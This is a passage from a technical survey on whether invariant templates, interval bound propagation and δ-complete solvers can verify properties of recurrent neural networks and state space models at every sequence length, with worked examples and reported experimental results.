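An incomplete search can miss an invariant that the template contains and the check would accept. Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, gives the example of a counter that runs from 0 to 42 and starts again. The interval [0, 42] proves that the counter stays below 1,000. Widening, a standard method, computes [0, 0], [0, 1] and [0, 2], extrapolates to "at least 0", and cannot recover a proof afterwards. If the counter may start anywhere between 0 and 42, the same method succeeds, even though it has less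 information about the program.

### Existence as a statement about real numbers

For a ReLU network and a fixed number of linear inequalities, an algorithm can decide whether a suitable invariant exists. Let the template be the set of states h with Ah ≤ b, where the matrix A has k rows and all its entries are unknown, as are those of b. Let f(h, x) be the next state. The question is whether there are A and b such that, for all states h and all allowed inputs x,

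- Ah₀ ≤ b,
- if Ah ≤ b, then A f(h, x) ≤ b, and
- if Ah ≤ b, then h is not a bad state.

Because f consists of finitely many linear pieces, this statement uses only addition, multiplication and order, so Tarski's algorithm can decide it. The algorithm uses quantifier elimination, which replaces a statement containing "for all" or "there is" with an equivalent one that contains neither. For the one-unit network and the template [0, c], eliminating v and x from the second condition leaves c ≥ 6.

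Monniaux (2017), in *On the decidability of the existence of polyhedral invariants in transition systems*, states this result for sets defined by at most k linear constraints. The number k must be fixed because it determines the number of unknowns in the statement. The same argument covers templates that use "or" or polynomial inequalities.

The parameters range over all real numbers, and restricting them to rational ones can lose proofs. For example, the linear update (a, b) → (a + b, a), starting from (1, 0), never reaches (0, 0). With φ = (1 + √5)/2, each step multiplies φa + b by φ, so the half-plane φa + b ≥ 1 is an inductive invariant that proves this. Any half-plane whose boundary has a different slope contains a point that the update moves outside it. Since φ is irrational, no single inequality with rational coefficients can serve as the invariant, and a search over rational coefficients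 is incomplete for the template of all half-planes.

General quantifier elimination is very slow. In *Linear Invariant Generation Using Non-Linear Constraint Solving*, Colón, Sankaranarayanan and Sipma (2003) remove the "for all" more directly, using Farkas' lemma. By this lemma, if a list of linear inequalities has at least one solution, another inequality follows from the list exactly when adding non-negative multiples of the listed ones gives that inequality or a stronger one. The condition "for all states" then becomes "there are multipliers".

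For the one-unit network, suppose the ReLU is on, so the next state is v/2 + x. The known inequalities are v ≤ c and x ≤ 3. Multiplying them by μ and λ and adding gives

μv + λx ≤ μc + 3λ

The left side equals v/2 + x when μ = 1/2 and λ = 1, so the next state is at most c/2 + 3. Requiring this to be at most c gives c ≥ 6 again. When the ReLU is off, the next state is 0, so c ≥ 0 is enough. The constraints are non-linear in general because the term μc is a product of two unknowns.

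In one of the paper's examples, a program starts with i = 2 and j = 0, then repeatedly either adds 4 to i, or adds 2 to i and 1 to j. The method finds that every inductive inequality follows from j ≥ 0 and i ≥ 2j + 2. For another program, it finds the obvious invariant i ≥ 1, which an analysis with widening misses.

Colón and colleagues prove that a set of k linear inequalities is inductive if and only if it satisfies their constraints. Their method is therefore complete for properties that such a set can prove, but not for all true linear properties. They designed it for programs in which each step is a list of linear inequalities. A ReLU step follows one of several such lists, depending on which units are active, so N units may require 2ᴺ groups of constraints.

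The amount of computation required also limited their experiments. With more than one inequality, they could solve the constraints exactly only for the smallest systems. For a simulated robot, even one inequality gave a result too large to simplify, so they set some coefficients to zero and looked for inequalities in at most two variables. With these they proved that the robot never reaches the point x = 9, y = 12, but the search was complete only for this smaller template.

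### Templates with fixed directions

The problem is easier if the user chooses the matrix A and leaves only the limits b unknown. Examples of such templates are intervals and octagons, which also bound sums and differences of two variables. With A fixed, the whole statement is linear for a ReLU network.

If two sets in a template of the form Ah ≤ b are inductive, their intersection is also inductive and has the same form. The template therefore has a smallest inductive invariant, which proves every property that any invariant in the template can prove. A verifier that computes this invariant has finished the search, and if the invariant does not prove the property, the template is inadequate.

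Gawlitza and Monniaux compute this set with strategy iteration, a technique from game theory. For the one-unit network with w = 1/2, the starting state and the "off" case require the upper limit c to be at least 0, and the "on" case requires it to be at least c/2 + 3. The method starts with c = 0. The "on" case gives a higher value, so the method switches to that case and uses linear programming to find the largest c with c ≤ c/2 + 3, which is 6. Neither case now gives a higher value, so the method stops. Repeating the network's step instead would approach 6 but never reach it.

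The method halts after at most exponentially many rounds. Gawlitza and Monniaux also prove that deciding whether a suitable invariant exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The class Σ₂ᵖ lies one level above NP and contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?" For programs in general, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even if the template is a single upper limit on one variable, because one step of the program can be complicated.

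### Any number of inequalities

The decision procedure fails if the invariant may be any polyhedron (the solution set of a finite list of linear inequalities). Monniaux (2026) proves in *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* that no algorithm can take any program with branches and linear arithmetic and decide whether a suitable polyhedron exists, even if the program has only six numerical variables.

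The proof starts from a two-counter program and adds a variable t that counts its steps and a variable y that adds up the values of t. After t steps, y is t(t + 1)/2, so the point (t, y) lies on a parabola. After every step of the program, copies t′ and y′ of these numbers run back down by the rule

(t′, y′) → (t′ − 1, y′ − t′)

From (3, 6), which is on the parabola, they pass through (2, 3) and (1, 1) to (0, 0), and the program takes its next step. From (3, 5), below the parabola, they end at (0, −1), which leads to the bad state. From (3, 7), above it, they end at (0, 1), where no rule applies. The actual run stays on the parabola, so the bad state is unreachable whether or not the program stops.

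A suitable polyhedron exists exactly when the program stops. If the program stops, its run has finitely many points, and a bounded polyhedron can enclose them without including any point from which the system reaches the bad state. If the program runs forever, any polyhedral invariant must contain infinitely many points of the parabola, so it extends without limit in some direction in which t′ grows. Along a ray in that direction, y′ changes at a constant rate while the parabola rises ever faster, so the polyhedron also contains points below the parabola, from which the system reaches the bad state.

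Every system in this proof is safe, so the undecidable question is whether a polyhedron can prove that safety. A search can still use Tarski's algorithm to decide whether a polyhedron defined by one inequality would work, then two, then three, and so on. It will find a suitable polyhedron if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever. "Complete for polyhedra" may therefore mean only that a tool always finds such a proof when one exists, not that it can report when none does.

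Monniaux's earlier proof, from 2017, needed a quadratic condition in the program to exclude points off the parabola. He leaves the problem open for programs with two to five variables. Extending the theorem to ReLU networks would need a separate proof, because they are continuous, while his programs can switch abruptly from one rule to another.

One result about finite unions of polyhedra does cover recurrent networks. *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues, 2019) studies a system that multiplies its state by one of two rational matrices at every step. A state space model whose input selects the matrix works this way. The paper proves that no algorithm can always decide whether some finite union of polyhedra proves that the state never reaches a given point. The proof uses 336 state variables, or 27 if the polyhedra must include their boundaries.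 The problem is decidable if there is only one matrix and the polyhedra must include their boundaries.

Unions of polyhedra can also be inadequate for very simple networks. Fijalkow and colleagues describe a linear update that rotates the plane by a fixed angle and never brings a point back to where it started. The point (1, 0) stays on the unit circle forever. The whole plane is the only finite union of polyhedra that contains this point and is inductive. The circle is also inductive, and a template with one quadratic equation can express it.

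| Form of the invariant | Can an algorithm decide whether one proves the property? |
|---|---|
| Fixed directions, unknown limits | Yes, for ReLU networks |
| At most k linear inequalities | Yes, for ReLU networks |
| Any finite number of linear inequalities | No, for programs with branches and linear arithmetic |
| Any finite union of polyhedra | No, even for state space models that choose between two matrices |

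### Cook's relative completeness

The phrase "relatively complete" has an older meaning in program verification. In 1978, Stephen Cook proved that Hoare logic, a system of rules for proving that a program meets its specification, is complete under two assumptions. The first is that the language for describing states can express every intermediate condition a proof needs, including loop invariants. The second is that the prover has access to an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given statement in that language is true.

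Cook's theorem shows that the proof rules have no gaps, so any remaining failure comes from the language or the missing oracle. Completeness relative to a template also distinguishes failures of the method from limits of its language, but it does not assume that the template can express the necessary invariant, and it replaces the oracle with an algorithm that halts.

The two assumptions in Cook's theorem are hard to satisfy together in practice. Monniaux points out that a certain class of arithmetic formulas can exactly describe the reachable states of any ordinary integer program, but that no algorithm can check in general whether such a formula is inductive.

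### Bounds that grow with time

In 2020, Jacoby and colleagues used a template to avoid unrolling, which they described as the only general approach at the time. They turn a recurrent network into what they call a snapshot network, a feed-forward network for one arbitrary step:

1. They replace each memory unit, which holds a value from the previous step, with an ordinary input m.
2. They add an input t for the time, which may be any real number from 1 to a limit T_max.
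3. They require α(t − 1) ≤ m ≤ β(t − 1), with separate slopes α and β for each memory unit.
4. They ask a feed-forward verifier whether these conditions allow a bad output.

The snapshot network has only one more neuron than the original, however large T_max is. A separate query checks that the bounds are inductive, meaning that values within them at time t lead to values within them at time t + 1. If the bounds are inductive and the snapshot network cannot produce a bad output, the property holds up to T_max. If it can produce one, the property may still hold, because the bounds may allow memory values that the real network never has at that time.

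Every query includes the limit T_max, so the method as published proves bounded properties. Sometimes the invariant also depends on the limit. Jacoby and colleagues give an example in which one unit is at most 3t at step t and a unit in the next layer sums its outputs. The second unit can reach 3t(t + 1)/2, so no linear bound with a fixed slope holds for all t. Up to step 5, it is at most 9t, and they use 9(t − 1) as the bound on its memory.

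That bound is true but not inductive, if the second unit uses weights of 1 as the paper's derivation implies. At t = 4, the bounds allow a memory of 27 and a new input of 12, for a total of 39, but the memory bound at the next step is 36. A slope that passes the check up to step 5 must be at least 12. The output bound at step 5 is then at least 63, which is too weak to prove the paper's property that the output stays below 60. The true maximum is 45, so the property holds, but the template can't prove it even in this small example.

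For a single memory unit, a binary search finds the upper slope. The search tries a larger slope if the current one is not inductive, and a smaller one if it is inductive but too weak. It stops when the remaining range is narrower than a small constant ε, and an answer of "false" at that point means only that the search found no proof.

Jacoby and colleagues prove that the reduction is sound but give no completeness theorem for the search. The search can miss a solution that lies in a range narrower than ε. For the network with w = 1 and the property "v stays below 15.001 up to step 5", the only suitable slopes lie between 3 and 3.00025, so a search with ε = 0.001 may stop without trying any of them.

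The form of the bounds is a more serious limitation. With w = 1/2, the smallest inductive slope is still 3, because the state can rise from 0 to 3 in the first step. The resulting output bound for T_max = T is 1.5T + 1.5, which proves that v stays below 6 only up to step 2. By step 20 the bound is 31.5. A constant upper limit would work much better, but every upper bound in this template starts at 0.

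### Several memory units

When memory units in the same layer feed into each other, changing one slope can invalidate another. In an example adapted from Jacoby and colleagues, two non-negative units receive an input x between −3 and 3:

v₁ = ReLU(m₁ + m₂ − x) and v₂ = ReLU(−m₁ + m₂ + x)

Upper slopes of 8 and 0 satisfy the condition for v₁ but not for v₂, which can become positive. The second slope has to be at least 3. With a second slope of 3, v₁ can reach 16 + 6 + 3 = 25 at step 3, above its limit of 24, so the first slope has to rise to 9.

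Jacoby and colleagues use a mixed-integer solver to find all of a layer's initial slopes together, with constraints for every step up to T_max. They state that the solver either returns a valid invariant or correctly reports that none exists. This guarantee covers only the initial invariant. If that invariant is too weak, they run the solver again and require every bound to be tighter by a small amount.

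This second stage can miss proofs because no solution can tighten every bound when some are already as tight as possible, even if others could still improve. The overlap argument for fixed directions suggests a better method for a single recurrent layer. The smallest invariant of this form has the smallest total width, so a solver that finds the exact minimum total width finds this invariant in one run. If that invariant fails to prove the property, no other choice of slopes can.

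They tested their tool, RnnVerify, on six speaker-recognition networks with about 220 neurons each. For each query, the tool tried to prove that changing the inputs by at most 0.01 could not lift the second-ranked speaker above the first at step T_max. Using 25 voice samples and every T_max from 2 to 20 gave 2,850 queries. The tool proved 1,919 (67%) and left 931 undecided. The median time was 5.39 seconds, and the longest run took 5,701 seconds.

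The table gives the number of samples, out of 25, for which the tool proved robustness.

| Memory units, by layer | T_max = 2 | T_max = 3 | T_max = 5 | T_max = 10 | T_max = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

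Jacoby and colleagues attribute the decline to the bounds, which keep loosening while the real values usually grow little. In a few cases, the tool proved more samples at a longer horizon than at a shorter one, which they traced to numerical instability in the solvers. The checks were therefore not always exact in practice.

The method's strength was speed at long horizons. On a smaller network, it solved a query with T_max = 180 in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify, the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues, had produced no answer after 24 hours. However, the linear bounds were good enough for this smaller network.

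### Searching without a template

The first method for unbounded properties of recurrent controllers, by Hosseini and Lomuscio, tests only one candidate invariant, the set of all safe environment states. It computes the actions that the controller could take in those states and checks whether any of them leads outside the set. Hosseini and Lomuscio claim soundness but not completeness. The method fails to prove safety whenever the system is safe only because it stays in a smaller part of the set.

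The later method of Hosseini and colleagues computes sets of states without limiting their shape in advance. It runs two searches side by side, up to a chosen depth k.

One search runs forward from the initial states, like the exhaustive search for fixed-width networks, but handles a whole set of states at each step. It returns "false" if it finds a bad state and "true" if a step adds no new states. The published algorithm starts checking for bad states after the first step, so the user has to check the initial states separately.

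The other search starts from the whole state space and repeatedly applies the system's step. After t rounds, it has the set of states the system could occupy if it had started anywhere t steps earlier. These sets can only shrink, and no step can leave any of them. If one of them contains no bad state, and the real system was safe until then, the answer is "true". If neither search succeeds by depth k, the answer is "unknown".

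Without the depth limit, the forward search halts on every unsafe system. On a safe system, it halts only if finitely many steps are enough to reach every reachable state. That condition holds for every fixed-width network and for the example in which z stays at 0, but not for the one-unit network with w = 1/2, where every step adds new states.

The search from the whole state space can succeed on that network, depending on the property and the state space. If the states range from 0 to 10, the upper end of the set after t rounds is 6 + 4 · 2⁻ᵗ, which gives 8, 7, 6.5 and so on. Nine rounds are enough to prove that v stays below 6.01, but the search never proves that v stays below 6, however many rounds it runs. If the state space contains all non-negative numbers, the set never shrinks, and the search proves no upper bound.

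Both searches behave this way only if they represent the sets exactly. Hosseini and colleagues also allow interval bounds, but then an apparent violation may be spurious, so the tool must return "unknown" instead of "false". In the example with z, the intervals grow forever, so the forward search no longer halts.

They also ran the algorithm with k = 9 on two larger controllers for the pole-balancing task that the 16-unit controller failed. For a controller with two recurrent layers of 16 units, the tool proved all four angle limits in 5.3 to 11.7 seconds. For a controller with one layer of 32 units, the forward search found an invariant for the tightest limit, π/40, at depth 3 after 41.3 seconds.

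An invariant that proves the limit π/40 also proves every looser one, and the forward search computes the same sets whatever the limit is. But for the same 32-unit controller, the runs for π/30 and π/10 timed out after 10,000 seconds. Hosseini and colleagues do not explain the difference.

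## When interval bounds stay exact over any number of steps

Computing exact sets of states becomes slow as a network grows, but computing intervals stays fast. Interval bound propagation (IBP), which Hosseini and colleagues try before their exact method, updates one interval for each hidden unit at every step, so each new item takes the same amount of computation however long the sequence is. The result is a box, the set of states whose coordinates all lie in their intervals. For the one-unit network with w = 1/2, the interval matches the true range of the state at every step, but for other networks the intervals grow without limit while the true state stays small.

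### Loss within a step and loss across steps

IBP can lose precision within a single step. The minGRU, a simplified GRU whose gate depends only on the input, computes its new state as (1 − z)h + zg, where h is the old state, g is a candidate value and z is the gate. If h and g are both 1, the new state is 1 for every z. But if z can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, IBP bounds each term separately between 0.4 and 0.6, and so bounds their sum between 0.8 and 1.2.

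Interval bounds can also lose precision across steps, even if each step computes the tightest possible box. Suppose the possible states fill the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates, and each step rotates the plane by 45 degrees. After one step the square's corners lie on the axes, and the tightest box around it reaches from −1.41 to 1.41 in both coordinates. After two steps the true set is the original square again, but IBP rotates the larger box and gives bounds of −2 to 2. The error compounds because each later step starts from a box that is already too large. Ramon Moore described this wrapping effect in his 1966 book *Interval Analysis*.

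Xie and Alanwar consider updates of the form hₜ = Tₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ with h₀ = 0, where Tₜ and uₜ may take any values in given sets, independently at each step. Starting from the point 0, a verifier repeatedly computes the tightest box around everything that one step can produce from the current box. They call the boxes "exact in time" if, after any number of steps, the computed box is the tightest one around the reachable states. This definition excludes only the loss across steps.

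The completeness of abstract interpretation, on which this definition rests, is an equation between boxes. Write f(S) for the states that one step produces from a set S, and ρ(S) for the tightest box around S. As *Making Abstract Domains Condensing* explains, boxes are complete for f if

ρ(f(S)) = ρ(f(ρ(S))) for every set S,

so that replacing S by its box before the step makes no difference to the box after it. Completeness in this sense depends only on the family of shapes and the update, not on how cleverly a programmer implements the step. It also carries over to repetition. *Incompleteness of States w.r.t. Traces in Model Checking* recalls that the abstract computation then ends with the tightest shape around everything the exact computation reaches. *Elusive but Coverable* (2026) describes such completeness as rare.

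Xie and Alanwar require the equation only for the sets that arise when the network starts from 0. Suppose each coordinate of a two-unit network becomes 0.4(h₁ + h₂) plus an independent input. For the states (s, −s) with s between −1 and 1, h₁ + h₂ is always 0. The box around those states also contains (1, 1), where 0.4(h₁ + h₂) is 0.8, so boxes are not complete for this update. They are still exact in time, because the network can reach the top corner of every box that arises from 0.

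### Why boxes are exact for Mamba and minGRU

In Mamba and minGRU layers, each coordinate of the state, or channel, follows its own update:

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ

The decay aₜ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much of the old state remains. The injection uₜ is the new contribution to the state. Both depend on the layer's recent inputs but never on h. At each step, IBP first computes an interval for aₜ and another for uₜ. Xie and Alanwar call these intervals coefficient boxes.

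Given these intervals, exactness follows by induction. Let H be the largest state the channel can have before a step. Since a is never negative, a smaller state cannot give a larger ah + u for the same a and u. The largest next state therefore comes from H, the largest u and whichever end of a's interval gives the larger result. IBP computes this number, and the channel can reach it because H is reachable and a and u can take those values. The same argument applies to the smallest state, and to updates that mix coordinates if every entry of the matrix is nonnegative.

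If the coefficient boxes stay the same at every step, the interval settles down. Write the state's interval as c ± r and the injection's as u₀ ± s, and let the decay range over a₀ ± d, with largest value a₀ + d < 1. For any allowed values,

ah + u − (a₀c + u₀) = (a − a₀)c + a(h − c) + (u − u₀)

The three terms on the right are at most d|c|, (a₀ + d)r and s in size. A valid update is therefore

c → a₀c + u₀ and r → (a₀ + d)r + d|c| + s

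Setting the new values equal to the old ones gives the steady-state interval:

c\* = u₀/(1 − a₀) and r\* = (d|c\*| + s)/(1 − a₀ − d)

A state inside this interval stays inside it, because the bound for the next state is the same interval. With a decay of exactly 1/2 and an injection between 0.9 and 1.1, the interval runs from 1.8 to 2.2. The formula is slightly loose if the decay varies. For a decay between 0.4 and 0.6 and the same injection range, it gives 1.25 to 2.75, while the tightest steady interval is 1.5 to 2.75.

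In both examples, the interval excludes the starting state 0, so it is not an inductive invariant for the whole run. This matters for the certificates below.

Bounds that are exact over time also don't guarantee exact bounds on the whole network. Take two channels with decay 1/2 that read the same input between −3 and 3. Each stays between −6 and 6, and their difference is always 0, but the box allows differences of up to 12. In deeper layers, the coefficient boxes depend on the states below, and the overestimate can grow with distance. In Xie and Alanwar's two-layer example, an early input's effects cancel almost completely in the true output, but IBP adds up their sizes, so the overestimate grows in proportion to the distance.

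On ordinary trained models with nonnegative decays, they found that IBP overstated the effect of tiny input changes by a factor of 508 to 178,000. The factor barely changed as the context grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens (here, words), although no theorem predicts this. The recurrence did not measurably loosen the bounds, but they were already very loose.

### A shrinking state inside a growing box

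A small linear update shows how badly boxes can fail:

hₜ = U hₜ₋₁ + (½, ½)xₜ, with U = 0.6 (1 1; −1 1) and every xₜ between −ε and ε

The semicolon separates the rows of U. This matrix rotates the plane by 45 degrees and multiplies every length by 0.6√2, or about 0.849. The state would shrink to 0 without new inputs, and its length never exceeds 4.67ε even when inputs continue.

The minus sign doesn't affect the width of the box IBP computes, because subtracting an uncertain number adds as much uncertainty as adding it. If both coordinates have radius r, the next radius is 0.6r + 0.6r + ε/2 = 1.2r + ε/2. After t steps, the radius is 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1). The table gives all radii in units of ε.

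| Step | True radius of h₁ | True radius of h₂ | IBP radius of each | Disk radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 1.72 | 1.55 | 3.72 | 2.61 |
| 10 | 2.51 | 2.10 | 12.98 | 3.76 |
| 20 | 2.92 | 2.58 | 93.34 | 4.49 |
| 50 | 3.03 | 2.68 | 22,749 | 4.67 |

The property "both coordinates stay between −4ε and 4ε" holds at every length, and the region it describes is a box. But no bounded box is inductive here, so the box template is inadequate for proving the property.

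*Making Abstract Interpretations Complete* (Giacobazzi, Ranzato and Scozzari, 2000) shows how to make an incomplete family of shapes complete by adding as little as possible. For this U, adding limits on h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ is enough, which turns the boxes into octagons. The new h₁ is 0.6(h₁ + h₂) plus half the input, and the new sum is 1.2h₂ plus the input, so each limit after a step depends on only one limit before it. The octagons give the true radii in the table at every step. However, for a rotation that never returns to its starting direction when repeated, the repair would need limits in infinitely many directions.

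Disks avoid this problem, because a rotated disk is still a disk. State space models such as the complex version of S4D store pairs of coordinates as complex numbers and multiply each one by a fixed complex number λ, which rotates and rescales it. Xie and Alanwar prove that the radius of the bounding disk is at most π/2 (about 1.57) times the distance from its centre to the farthest reachable state. Each input adds a line segment to the set of possible states, but the disk grows by half the segment's length in every direction. Averaged over all directions, the segment extends the set by only 2/π of that amount, which gives the factor π/2.

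Disks are not exact over multiple steps, although the loss of precision stays bounded. At step 2 of the example, the farthest reachable state is 1.21ε from the centre, while the disk's radius is 1.31ε. If λ depends on the input, as it would in a selective model with rotation, no constant factor bounds this loss for all such models.

Xie and Alanwar tested boxes and disks on two trained complex S4D models with accuracies of 88% and 84.5%. With boxes, IBP overstated the effect of tiny changes by a factor of about 10⁶⁵ on the document alone. With disks, the factor stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 at every context length, including the infinite limit.

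### A contracting LSTM whose box stays wide

The same matrix causes trouble inside an LSTM. Xie and Alanwar build a cell with two hidden units and biases that hold its gates almost fully open or shut. Its update is then close to

hₜ = tanh(tanh(U hₜ₋₁ + (½, ½)xₜ))

Since tanh never stretches distances, the true state still contracts. For inputs between −ε and ε, any two reachable states are at most about 9.3ε apart. Each step replaces the IBP radius r with roughly tanh(tanh(1.2r + ε/2)). Near 0 this multiplies r by 1.2 per step, and growth stops only when tanh flattens out, at a radius of about 0.472. For any ε above 0, however small, the limiting box is at least 0.94 wide, out of a possible width of 2 for hidden values between −1 and 1.

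With ε = 10⁻⁸, the box reaches half that width after 90 steps. At step 400 it is 0.943 wide, while the actual states from 2,000 random input sequences span less than 4 × 10⁻⁸. At any fixed step, the box shrinks to a point as ε goes to 0, so a test on short sequences with small enough changes would miss the problem.

Trained LSTM and GRU classifiers behaved similarly. Xie and Alanwar measured the largest change to one token that a method could prove harmless. With interval bounds, that change shrank within 16 steps to at most 0.012% of its value for an adjacent token, and at distances of 128 steps or more they proved nothing. Zonotopes, which also record linear relations between coordinates, worked over longer distances when they could store more of these relations. Nobody knows whether any fixed-size description works for gated cells at every length.

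### Contexts repeated any number of times

For Mamba, minGRU and a real-valued version of S4D, Xie and Alanwar use the steady-state interval to produce certificates, proofs that a classifier's prediction stays the same for every input in a stated set. The input is a document preceded by K copies of some text. Each token may vary within a box, and each copy may vary differently. In a network with several layers, each layer's steady intervals serve as the next layer's repeated inputs.

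Their first certificate covers only the limit as K goes to infinity, so a property it proves may not hold for a particular finite K. In the example with decay 1/2 and injections between 0.9 and 1.1, suppose the repeated text and the document are one token each, and the property is "the final state is above 1.45". In the limit the state stays between 1.8 and 2.2, so the property holds. With one copy of the repeated text, two injections of 0.9 give a final state of 0.45 + 0.9 = 1.35, which violates the property.

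The second certificate covers every number of copies, including none. In this example, the centre of the interval after k copies is (1 − 2⁻ᵏ) · 2, which lies between 0 and the steady value 2. An interval that covers all these centres, widened by the largest possible radius, contains the state for every k. The certificate proves that the final state lies between 0.9 and 2.2, which is the tightest closed interval that holds for all K. Computing it takes a fixed number of passes over the repeated text, whatever the value of K.

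A variant replaces every context token with a box around a chosen set of tokens, and covers every sequence of those tokens at every length. These boxes contain many points that represent no token, so the bounds are much looser.

The certificates don't cover a different repeated text, tokens outside the chosen set, or inserted or deleted words. The text must also come before the document. Xie and Alanwar prove that if arbitrarily long text may follow the document, no method that encloses all outputs in one set per document can certify two documents with different labels. The document's influence fades as more text follows, so the outputs for the two documents become almost identical, but the certificates would require a fixed gap between them.

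### Training models to keep their certificates

Xie and Alanwar trained small two-layer models to classify film reviews, with licence text as the repeated context. For ordinary models and changes of 10⁻⁸ to the numbers that represent each token, the infinite-context certificate succeeded on 84% to 93.5% of the reviews, but the certificate for every number of copies of the licence text succeeded on at most 0.5%. When words could change to near-synonyms, ordinary models had no certificates.

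Certified training adds a penalty for wide bounds. In a first study, the penalty used the review without any context. The table gives the share of reviews certified against synonym changes, averaged over three training runs for each design.

| Model | Review alone | Infinite context | Every number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 47.6% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| minGRU | 52.3% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Real-valued S4D | 42.5% | 39.8% | 33.2% |

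These models classified only 62% to 68% of unmodified reviews correctly. The LSTM and GRU models trained in this way gave the same label to every review.

Xie and Alanwar trace most of the lost Mamba and minGRU certificates to channels that forget very slowly. In these designs, the injection contains the factor 1 − a. If the rest of the injection has radius g, the state's radius is g(1 − aᴷ) after K steps and g at steady state. At a = 0.9999, the radius after 512 tokens is only 5% of g. Training can therefore reduce the penalty on a 512-token review by slowing a channel, without narrowing the infinite-context interval. Their S4D layer has no such factor, so slowing a channel does not shrink its 512-token interval in this way.

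In a second study, the penalty used the bounds for every number of copies, and a cap stopped channels from retaining information for much longer than 512 tokens. The minGRU models reached 83.7% accuracy on unmodified reviews and had certificates for every number of copies on 72.2% of them, 2.8 points below the share certified for the review alone. Mamba kept 99% of its certificates, but its accuracy averaged 9.9 points lower than with a similar recipe without these changes, and two of the three runs ended below the 78% minimum the researchers had set in advance.

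The certificates succeeded on 85.5% of reviews for Mamba and 75.7% for minGRU when one token was repeated any number of times. They succeeded on none with sets of 8 or 64 tokens.

The cap also limits what the models can remember. After 4,096 neutral tokens, the capped models retained no detectable trace of the review. On a separate task that required memory, only a cap of 2,048 tokens, twice the span the task needed, both kept the certificates for every number of copies and stayed within 5 points of the memory performance of ordinary certified training.

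## Completeness up to a margin

Many of the questions that a verifier cannot answer are ties, in which the largest output equals the threshold exactly or comes arbitrarily close to it. A weaker guarantee avoids ties by requiring the right answer only when the property holds or fails by more than a chosen margin.

### Two answers that can both be correct

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, made this promise precise. Their formulas may contain any function that a program can compute to any desired accuracy, including exponentials, but every variable must lie in a bounded interval. They write each formula as equations f(x) = 0 joined by "and" and "or". For a chosen δ > 0, the "δ-weakening" of the formula replaces each equation with |f(x)| ≤ δ. A δ-complete procedure always halts with one of two answers:

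- "unsat" means that the original formula has no solution.
- "δ-sat" means that the δ-weakening has a solution.

If the original formula has no solution but its weakening does, both answers are correct, and the procedure may return either.

A verification query describes a violation, so "unsat" proves the exact network is safe at the chosen horizon. "δ-sat" means the network violates the property, or would violate it if the values in the query shifted by at most δ. A δ-complete verifier is therefore sound, and can err only by raising false alarms within the margin.

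For the one-unit network with tanh and w = 1/2, the largest state after two steps is about 0.99817. Suppose we treat the two steps as a single function and check whether the state can reach c, with δ = 0.0001. The answer must be "δ-sat" for c = 0.9981 and "unsat" for c = 0.9983. For c = 0.9982, either answer is allowed.

If the query instead has a separate equation for each step, every step may be off by δ. In the ReLU version, these errors add up to less than 2δ when w = 1/2, but they can reach Tδ after T steps when w = 1. The tolerance on the output can therefore be much larger than the δ the user set.

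To prove that δ-complete procedures exist, Gao and colleagues test a finite grid of points. Applied to the question of whether a network's output can reach c, the method has three steps:

1. Choose a grid so fine that the output changes by less than δ/4 between any input and the nearest grid point.
2. Compute the output at every grid point with an error below δ/8.
3. Answer "δ-sat" if some computed output is at least c − δ/2, and "unsat" otherwise.

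If the answer is "δ-sat", the true output at that grid point is above c − 5δ/8, so the weakened query has a solution. If the answer is "unsat", every true output on the grid is below c − 3δ/8, so every other output is below c − δ/8 and none reaches c. The method avoids Tarski's open question about exponentials because it never tests whether two real numbers are exactly equal.

The grid is too large for practical use. With δ = 0.01, the two-step tanh query needs about 3.2 million points, and a ten-step query needs more than 10³³. Practical solvers instead split the input region into boxes and use interval arithmetic to discard parts that cannot contain a solution. Gao and colleagues prove that such a solver is δ-complete exactly when its discarding step never enlarges a box, never discards a real solution, and keeps a box only if interval arithmetic cannot rule out a solution there. In the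 worst case, the problem is still NP-complete for functions such as exp and sine.

*δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) applies the idea to hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. It covers trigonometric functions and the solutions of many differential equations, so a verifier would not need the piecewise-linear approximations that Hosseini and colleagues used for a pendulum's equations.

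A δ-complete solver can also check a proposed inductive invariant, which would prove a property at every length, but the check is guaranteed to succeed only if the invariant has some slack. In the one-unit ReLU network with w = 1/2, a step from the interval [0, 6.5] leads to at most 6.25, so a solver with a small enough δ must accept the interval. The interval [0, 6] is also inductive, but a step from it can lead to exactly 6, so the solver may raise a false alarm however small δ is.

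### A finite horizon that covers every length

If a network forgets old inputs quickly enough, a verifier can settle an unbounded property without an invariant. Suppose that one step shrinks the distance between any two states by a factor q below 1 when both receive the same input:

‖f(h, x) − f(h′, x)‖ ≤ q ‖h − h′‖

Suppose also that every reachable state lies within a distance D of the starting state h₀, and that the outputs at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between those states. Finally, suppose that the same set of inputs is allowed at every step, regardless of the other inputs.

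Take any run longer than N steps, and compare it with a short run that starts at h₀ and reads only the last N inputs. When those inputs begin, the two states are at most D apart. After N steps they are at most qᴺD apart, so the two outputs differ by at most LqᴺD. If M is the largest output within N steps and S is the smallest upper bound on the output over all lengths, then

M ≤ S ≤ M + LqᴺD

To check the property "the output is at most c", a verifier computes M. The property is false if M > c, and true at every length if M + LqᴺD ≤ c. In all other cases the verifier increases N. If S and c differ by a margin γ > 0, the verifier finishes by the time LqᴺD falls below γ, which happens when

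N > ln(LD/γ) / ln(1/q)

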